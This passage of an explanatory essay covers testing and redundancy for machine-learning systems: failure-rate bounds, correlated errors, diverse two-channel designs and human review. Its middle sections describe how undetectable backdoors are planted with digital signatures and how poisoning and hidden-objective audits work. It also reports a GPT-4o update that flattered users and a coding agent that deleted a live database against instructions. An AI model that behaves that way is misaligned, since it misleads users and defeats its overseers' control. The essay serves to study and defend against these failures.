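| 1,000,000 | 0.03% |

At first, the clean record mainly counts against the second possibility. But even the better system should fail about ten times in a million tests. If a million tests show no failures, the most likely explanation is that the tests could not reveal them. Salako and Zhao mention that the test cases may be unusually easy or the oracle may miss failures. A few recorded failures would at least show that the tests can reveal them, and in some of Salako and Zhao's cases the assessor ends up more confident after seeing failures than after seeing none.

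If the program may be free of faults, confidence no longer collapses, but it stops rising. With a 70 per cent prior belief that there are no faults and a 10 per cent prior belief that the tests all have the same outcome, confidence cannot exceed 87.5 per cent in the worst case, because a fault-free program produces the same record as a faulty one checked by an uninformative test. To raise confidence further, the assessor needs evidence about the test, such as whether it catches deliberately inserted failures.

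### Could redundancy reduce the amount of testing?

If a system fails only when two independent units both fail, each unit can be far less reliable than the whole system. Showing directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails at most once in a million inputs takes about three million tests without a failure. With two independent units, it is enough to show that each fails at most once in a thousand inputs, which takes about 3,000 failure-free tests per unit (somewhat more for 95 per cent confidence that both claims hold).

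Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimate that direct evidence of the safety they consider necessary for automated driving would take at least 1.5 trillion images from German roads. Labelling those images by hand would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output. Using two independent perception systems would reduce the requirement to 52 million images, and using three would reduce it to 1.5 million.

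The saving disappears quickly if the units fail together. For two units that each fail with a small probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is about

ρp + p².

When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that one unit fails given that the other has. The table shows how reliable each unit must be for the pair to fail at most once in a million inputs.

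| Correlation ρ | Highest failure rate allowed for each unit | Clean tests per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00062 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.000004 | 750,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.0000017 | 1.8 million |

With a correlation of only 0.01, the two units need ten times as many tests as they would if they were independent. In Gottschalk and colleagues' own example, the same correlation raises the number of images required from 52 million to 37 billion.

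The tester also needs many inputs to show that the correlation is low. To establish that unit B fails on fewer than one in a thousand of unit A's failures, the tester needs to examine about 3,000 of A's failures. If A fails once in a thousand inputs, collecting them takes three million inputs, as many as a direct test of the whole system would need. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same result from the statistics of correlation coefficients.

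Butler and Finelli give an example for conventional software. Two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours, but they do so once in ten million. A tester who ran them for 100 years would have a more than 90 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure, and might conclude that the versions were independent. That conclusion would understate the risk of joint failure by a factor of a thousand.

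Gottschalk and colleagues then measured correlations between small neural networks. Two networks that read handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when they trained on the same images and 0.58 when they trained on separate ones. For small colour photographs, the figures were about 0.74 and 0.65. Changing the networks' design or starting values made hardly any difference.

They also tried penalising two networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and made the pair's combined answers nearly one percentage point more accurate. A severe penalty reduced it to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91 per cent to about 72 per cent. With five networks, a strong enough penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but accuracy fell again.

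Giving five networks different views of three-dimensional digits reduced the average correlation to about 0.25. This was the experiment closest to using different sensors, but each network was right only 70 to 82 per cent of the time. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the kind of redundancy they tested would reduce the necessary test data at most tenfold. The experiments used simple networks and toy images, and a camera paired with radar might do better. But a developer who wants the larger reduction must show a correlation thousands of times smaller than 0.25 while keeping the networks accurate.

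### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Two imperfect detectors can also be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a human reviewer finds 40 failures in a set of answers, an automatic checker finds 30, and 24 of the failures are found by both. Together they find 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 failures.

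The checker caught 24 of the reviewer's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also catches 60 per cent of all the failures, its 30 must be 60 per cent of the total, so the total is 50. The general formula is

N = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both,

which here is 40 × 30/24 = 50. Four failures probably remain. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the total a margin of about six either way, though it can't be below 46.

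The method assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not the reviewer caught it. In practice, both tend to catch the obvious ones. Suppose there are 80 failures, of which the reviewer finds 40 and the checker finds 30. If they worked independently, they would have 15 in common on average. Because both notice the obvious failures, they have 24 in common, and the formula gives a total of only 50 (40 × 30 / 24).

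Detectors with different specialities produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If the reviewer looks mainly for wrong facts and the checker for broken rules, they might both find only 12 of the same failures, and the estimate would rise to 100 even if the real total were lower.

Failures that neither detector can see have no effect on any of the three counts. The counts would be 40, 30 and 24 whether there were no such failures, 50 or 1,000. If there were 50, the real total would be 100, and the two detectors together would have caught 46 per cent of the failures rather than the calculated 92 per cent. A tester who put 0.92 into the formula 3/(nd) for later tests would then get a bound half as high as it should be.

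Two language models are a poor pair of detectors for this purpose if they tend to miss the same mistakes. A better pair would use different information, such as a judge that reads the answers and a later record of what happened to the customers. Even then, an estimated total close to the number of failures found is weak reassurance, because it may only mean that both detectors miss the same ones. An estimate far above that number shows that work remains.

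### Same score, different behaviour

Test scores can also fail to distinguish a good system from a bad one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models in a group scored almost the same on the usual test images, but their scores varied much more on photographs with altered contrast, or on images of the retina from a type of camera absent from the training data.

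Neither the training data nor the ordinary test determined how the models should treat unfamiliar inputs, so each model's behaviour on them was left to chance. A developer who chose the model with the highest test score would therefore be choosing its behaviour on those inputs almost at random. Adding more photographs from the familiar cameras to the test would measure the usual score more precisely but would not solve this problem.

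Those models are old, and random numbers do not always matter so much. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models at five sizes, with nine new sets of random numbers for each size. Most runs trained in much the same way, with a few outliers. The largest models had 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current ones, and developers can seldom afford to train a large model ten times to measure the effect of chance.

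### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and that users in a limited trial seemed to like it.

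Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the favourable figures than to the testers' impressions.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the standard evaluations measured other things and their detection probability for this failure was close to zero. The users' reactions may have been misleading. A person who enjoys flattery is more likely to approve of a flattering answer, so the failure could raise the score that was supposed to reveal it. OpenAI had also begun to use users' approval and disapproval as a training signal, so the training could miss the same failure as the trial. OpenAI thought this change had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

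The testers who had doubts did detect the problem. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such concerns about behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the other figures look good.

### Faults that no efficient test can find

Somebody could have written the evaluation that OpenAI was missing. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that people can plant faults in a model that no practical test of its answers would detect.

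The method uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a reasonable time. A dishonest developer adds such a check to a model. In a photograph, tiny changes in the brightness of certain pixels could encode a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the developer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

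The developer can make almost any photograph trigger the fault by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. A tester who found such a photograph without the secret key would have forged a signature. So if the signatures are secure, no efficient test that only submits inputs and observes the answers can distinguish the altered model from the original, except with negligible probability. A test is efficient if its running time does not grow too fast as the keys get longer.

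The 3/n bound still holds for this model. Its extra failure rate on ordinary photographs is practically zero, and 10,000 clean tests correctly show that it is low. But the bound applies only to photographs picked at random, so it gives no protection against an attacker who knows which input to send.

The theorem has limits. An engineer who can read the model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe faults that stay hidden even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data, but they prove this only for certain simple kinds of model, not for today's large language models, and under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The theorem also applies only to faults that were deliberately hidden. The ferry fault in the ship-naming system arose by accident, and a tester can find it by collecting enough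 photographs of ferries.

Recent work suggests that planting a simpler fault is easy. Souly, Rando and colleagues made language models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). About 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model had trained on far more clean text than the smallest.

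Faults of this kind can leave traces. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and failed. Four teams are too few to measure a detection rate, but the result fits the theory that testers who can see only the answers are at a disadvantage.

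In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner that works without knowing the trigger in advance. Poisoned models tend to memorise the documents that poisoned them, so the scanner extracts fragments of this text from the model and looks for phrases that produce unusual patterns in its internal activity and output. This works because the model learned the fault from examples. A fault built from digital signatures need not leave any examples to recover, so a clean scan cannot rule one out. An operator who suspects such a fault may have to try removing it without ever finding it.

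## Which kinds of redundancy still help?

Standby units depend on someone noticing a failure, and majority voting depends on the voters making different mistakes. Failures in learned systems are hard to notice, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. The more promising designs either don't require anyone to notice a failure or rely on something other than another model for independence.

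### A complex channel and a simple one

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand of at most 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, and it is simple enough that an engineer might reasonably argue it has no design faults.

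Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how strong such an argument is. Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. One can think of pB as the share of faulty channels among all those that comparable engineers might have built in a comparable way.

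The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. Finally, B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand, so learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

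P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby's result doesn't require knowing how the channels' failures are correlated, because a perfect channel doesn't fail even on hard demands. The result would not hold if 0.01 were the share of demands on which B fails, because B might then fail on every demand that A does, leaving the pair no more reliable than A alone.

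The bound is an average over many possible systems. Leaving hardware failures aside, about 99 of 100 power stations with these figures would have a perfect B and never miss a shutdown. The other station might miss one shutdown in 1,000, and its owner would not know that its B was imperfect. The FAA distrusts this kind of average when a few aircraft in a fleet are flying with a latent failure.

An assessor also has to estimate pA and pB, and the two estimates may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers were good (pA = 0.0002, pB = 0.002) or poor (pA = 0.0018, pB = 0.018). The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.0000164, which is 64 per cent higher than the product of the averages.

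Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a link can arise only from faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system should do. They allow for this with a probability C that the system is certain to fail:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates when there is no common fault. With C = 0.00001, the bound in the example doubles to 0.00002. Making A ten times more reliable would lower it only to 0.000011. British guidance for nuclear plants recommends not claiming a probability below 0.00001 for common-cause faults, so C often sets the limit.

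The evidence for B must come mostly from analysis. Littlewood and Rushby think that mathematical proof, combined with testing, could justify a PB of about 0.001. The main dangers, in their view, are a formal specification that doesn't express what the engineers meant and differences between the verified design and the program that runs. Their figures are judgements, since nobody has counted how often such proofs turn out to be worthless. A single failure in final testing invalidates the claim, and the engineers must then replace B entirely.

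### When the simple channel intervenes wrongly

A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down needlessly. Suppose a dangerous condition arises once in ten years and channel A misses one in 1,000 of them. A alone would then miss one necessary shutdown every 10,000 years, and adding channel B would prevent nearly all of these misses. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that B has a fault causing one needless shutdown a year, B adds on average one needless shutdown per century, or about 100 for every accident it prevents.

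This trade-off is worthwhile if an accident does more than 100 times as much harm as a needless shutdown, as it surely does for a reactor. It may not be worthwhile for an aircraft in flight, where an unnecessary intervention can cause a crash. When interventions are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby want much stronger evidence that B will not act wrongly, such as evidence that the chance of B having a fault that would make it do so is only one in a million.

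Even a faultless B can intervene wrongly if its rule is wrong. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset after receiving roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates implausible and treated them as a sign of a failed data connection, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor followed its specification, so proving it correct would not have prevented the incident.

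### When can a learned system have a simple partner?

Delseny and colleagues note that engineers usually use machine learning for tasks that are difficult for conventional programs, such as recognising objects in images. If a simple channel could name ships reliably, the ship-naming system would be unnecessary. A second learned system as B doesn't help either, because nobody can credibly argue that it is perfect. If pB is close to 1, the bound is little better than pA.

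But B only has to recognise danger and take a safe action, not do A's job. This works if a safe action exists and B can recognise the danger from quantities it measures without another learned system. For example, if the worst result of a wrong name is that the port sends a ship to a berth that is too small, B can check the ship's measured length and draught against the berth without needing the ship's name.

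Such a pair needs far less testing than a single system. By the formula 3/n, a single system would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to support a bound of one failure in 100,000 demands. In the pair, A needs only about 3,000, and the rest of the argument depends on the analysis of B.

The difficulty is that B's rule seldom covers every danger. If a share g of A's dangerous failures falls outside the rule, the bound becomes

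pA × (g + (1 − g) × pB).

With g = 0.2 and the earlier figures, this is 0.000208, about 21 times the original bound. Nearly all of it comes from the gap in the rule, so broadening the rule would help much more than proving B more rigorously. Retraining A can also raise g, just as the monitor's coverage fell in the simulated car. B remains correct after retraining, but the developer has to measure pA and g again.

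What B checks therefore matters as much as whether it checks correctly. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used the one that seemed healthier. That computer gave the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A backup system should have produced a low-fuel warning, but the displays showed its warnings only if both computers had failed.

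Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor checking the computers against their detailed requirements would not have found this problem. They recommend checking the conditions that keep the aircraft safe, such as having enough fuel in the tanks that feed the engines.

### Checks from outside the models

The fuel level is good evidence because it doesn't depend on what the computer reports about its own actions. Learned systems allow several checks of this kind.

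In one example, a complicated program searches for a mathematical proof and writes out every step, and a small program checks the steps. Littlewood and Rushby observe that this is itself an unequal pair. The core of one theorem prover, HOL Light, is only about 400 lines long. If the searching program makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the failure becomes visible. But the check doesn't show whether the theorem is the one that somebody needed.

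Developers can also run a program and see whether it crashes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which fully automated systems searched real software for security flaws. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. The organisers could count the nine misses only because they had planted those flaws.

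Sometimes the check comes later, for example when a ship docks and the harbour master reads its papers. Until then, an error can do harm. Some outcomes are never known. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Ghanem focuses on software that one family of models builds, defends and tests for weaknesses. If the models share blind spots, the builder may introduce flaws that the others miss. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which a checking model misses the builder's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. A ratio of one indicates independence. If the checking model misses 60 per cent of the builder's flaws and 20 per cent of the others, the ratio is three, and an estimate that assumed independence would put the miss rate for the builder's flaws at a third of its true value.

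Using models from different companies does not guarantee a low ratio, because the companies train on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites a comparison in which nine models made broadly the same coding errors. Mixing models still helps. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in 2026, using coding agents based on 23 models to write 48 versions of the missile program. Voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The shared failures were concentrated where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

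Ghanem concludes that mixed models can catch faults that are recognisable from the specification, but not errors in the specification itself. Suppose a hospital limits the size of each drug order but forgets to limit the daily total. An agent could then order the maximum dose five times in a day without breaking the rule. Every model that checks the orders against the rule will approve them, and a proof would confirm that they comply.

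Conventional checking tools don't share the models' blind spots, but each covers only certain kinds of fault. A tool that feeds a program random inputs can find crashes, but it won't detect that a program shows one customer's records to another without crashing. Ghanem reports no new experiment, and the claim that models fail together across all three roles remains a hypothesis.

### Making hidden failures visible

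A system can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low. Suppose the ship-naming system makes 100 errors in 10,000 photographs, and 60 of them are among its 1,000 least confident names. If it withholds those names, it makes 40 errors in 9,000 answers, which lowers its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.44 per cent. A clerk then has to name 1,000 ships, 940 of which the system would have named correctly. The system's confidence was higher for the 40 remaining errors, and they are as hidden as before.

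Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar trade-off in aircraft systems, where a monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function. The loss is usually less serious than the malfunction, provided another system can take over. A reactor can shut down and wait for an engineer, but an aircraft needs enough working equipment to reach a runway.

Another approach is to make failures reversible. Ghanem suggests letting a model act alone only within limits that a responsible person has set, and choosing actions that the organisation can undo in time. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. The company recovered the data from a backup, and the agent's supplier then separated test data from live data and made changes easier to undo. Reversing a failure still depends on detecting it before the last good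 backup expires.

Random audits do not depend on any sign that something is wrong. A team picks a share a of all answers at random and checks them thoroughly. If the auditors recognise every error they see, the probability that they find at least one of m errors is

1 − (1 − a)ᵐ.

A team that audits a random 1 per cent of answers has a 63 per cent chance of finding a fault that has caused 100 errors, and a 95 per cent chance if it has caused 300. The audit's main advantage over a monitor that uses confidence is that it is as likely to sample confident errors as hesitant ones. By auditing answers that raised no alarm, the team can also estimate how many errors a monitor is missing. Checking answers after delivery doesn't reduce availability, but it takes people's time. The audit is also a poor defence against a single disastrous mistake, because there is only a 1 per cent chance that the team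 will examine it.

### Replacing units and removing faults without finding them

Replacing the gas valve after 10 years instead of 20 would halve the longest time that a failure missed by the yearly test could stay hidden. This would lower the valve's probability of failure on demand from 0.013 to 0.0083, even if nobody discovered which of the old valves had stuck. However, the operator would discard many good valves, and the benefit depends on the new valve working when it arrives.

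Restarting a computer can similarly clear corrupted data from its memory. The faulty air data unit from the Airbus A330 worked normally after it was turned off and on again. But a restart can also erase useful information, such as the Boeing 777's record of its failed accelerometer.

Restarting a learned system may clear a misleading document from an agent's working notes, but it leaves the parameters unchanged. The ship-naming system would still mistake the same ferries for warships. Replacing the model with another company's might fix that fault but introduce others that nobody has found yet.

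In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose a way to remove faults from a model without finding them. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The method builds on an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 12 and 30, a user can pick a random number, say 45, and run the program on 12 + 45 and 30 − 45. If both answers are correct, they are 57 and 85 (because −15 wraps around to 85). These add up to 142, and keeping the last two digits gives 42.

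The user never asks for 12 + 30 directly, so it does not matter if the program always gets that sum wrong. All three steps are right in about 61 per cent of runs. If the user repeats the procedure with 101 different random numbers and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong about 1 per cent of the time. The redundancy comes from asking one program the same question in many ways.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that predict a number. Suppose the true answer follows a linear formula, or nearly so, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer for one input. The method randomly picks two other inputs that lie on a straight line with that one, gets the model's answers for both, and extrapolates from them to estimate the answer for the original input. It repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't matter. Using inputs close to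 the original would be less safe, because the attacker could have corrupted the answers for all of them.

This reduces accuracy. If the two points lie at distances 9 and 10 from the target, an error of 1 in each answer can become an error of 19 at the target. In general, the basic method's possible error grows in proportion to the number of input variables. A refined version reduces this growth if the errors in the true data are harmless noise. Goldwasser and colleagues have related methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, such as those a shallow decision tree can compute.

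The guarantees require the true answers to have one of these simple forms and the inputs to be spread evenly over a known range. The model must also be accurate on average, which a user can check with a modest number of examples. The attacker may control the model but not the true answers. Under these conditions, the method would remove accidental faults as well as planted ones, because it does not depend on how a fault arose. Nobody has shown that photographs of ships, or questions to a language model, meet these conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems.

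### People as a second unit

Operators often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. People don't learn the way models do and can use information that a model lacks. A person's errors may therefore differ more from the model's than a second model's errors would, though that depends on how the person works.

Suppose a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and a reviewer working alone would be wrong in 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases. If the reviewer instead sees the system's answers first and accepts 60 per cent of the wrong ones, 3 per cent of cases end in an undetected error, six times as many as with independent errors.

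Ghanem cites older evidence for this kind of influence. In a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, programmers who used an AI assistant of the time wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people who supervise reliable automation stop checking it carefully. This happened to both experts and novices, and training did not reliably prevent it. They became more watchful again when the automation's reliability varied.

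Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Ghanem wants researchers to test whether this makes reviewers' errors more independent of a model's, and the evidence so far is indirect. If a reviewer never overrules a system with a known error rate, they are probably not checking its output. An operator can test this by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

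Human review also depends on volume, since someone who must approve 10,000 answers in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each. Ghanem expects that checking a sample properly would catch more errors than approving everything in a hurry, though this too is untested. Regardless of volume, Ghanem says people should decide what the specification should require, who answers for the result, and when to stop the system, even if an independent device does the stopping.

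### Can redundancy make a system worse?

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the plants less secure. An added guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, which Sagan treats as a common-mode error. Guards might also do less because they expect others to act (social shirking), or the people running the plant might take more risks because they feel safer (overcompensation).

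Shirking can make two reviewers worse than one. A reviewer working alone might catch 80 per cent of errors, while two who rely on each other might each catch only 50 per cent. Even if the two miss errors independently, they catch only 75 per cent between them.

In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that such arguments show the need to think carefully about the number of guards, but don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy in Sagan's sense of little relevance and recommended an approach based on risk assessment. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common-mode error and shirking. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's hypotheses, but not how often these effects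 occur at real plants.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues more broadly against relying on redundancy in aviation. Extra units need sensors and switches to manage them, which makes the system harder to understand and adds parts that can fail. If engineers duplicate this equipment, the duplicates need managing too. Human error can also affect several seemingly separate units at once, as when the same mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of one Lockheed airliner.

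People can also miss a failure because they trust redundancy. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 near Indonesia. The aviation industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash, and it landed safely.

Downer also gives an invented example in which four engines are more dangerous than two. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten destroys the aircraft. Otherwise, the aircraft can fly on a single engine. The chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four.

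Engineers can reply that their own models already include this objection. Downer's example is the imperfect-coverage formula with q = 0.1 and c = 0.9, which leads to the same warning about adding units. Littlewood and Rushby also consider it unfair to dismiss redundancy just because failures are not independent. Airbus's flight control systems use software that separate teams wrote in different ways, and by 2009 they had flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. The complaint about complexity also applies less to a simple second channel, because its designers have to leave out everything it doesn't need.

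Downer accepts that different designs make a system more reliable, and objects mainly to using them as proof of a precise failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby share much of that concern, so their bound includes C. They still disagree with him about whether anyone can estimate C, and consider 0.00001 defensible for a well-studied system. But nobody had considered volcanic ash before 1982, and an estimate for causes that nobody has imagined rests on judgement, however carefully engineers calculate the rest.

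| Design | What it protects against | What it assumes | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby unit | Breakdown of the running unit | Somebody or something notices the breakdown, and the standby works | The standby has already failed |
| Voting among models | Errors that most of the models don't share | The models are usually right and their errors differ | Most of them give the same wrong answer |
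| Complex channel with a simple partner | Dangers covered by the simple channel's rule | The simple channel has no faults and a safe action exists | The danger lies outside the rule, or both channels rest on the same misunderstanding |
| Check by proof, execution or measurement | Errors that conflict with the evidence | The evidence does not depend on the model | The specification is wrong, or the check does not cover the fault |
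| Declining to answer | Errors made with low confidence | Somebody else can handle the declined cases | The system is confident and wrong |
| Random audit | Faults that cause many errors | The auditors recognise errors | The fault is rare, or the auditors make the same mistake |
| Periodic replacement or restart | Failures that build up in service | The new or restarted unit is sound | The fault is in the design or the parameters and comes back |
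| Removing faults without finding them | Planted or accidental errors on a small share of inputs | The true answers follow a simple known form, and the inputs are evenly spread | The true answers do not have that form |
| Human review | Errors that a person can recognise | The reviewer has the time and skill to judge independently | The reviewer follows the system's wrong answer |
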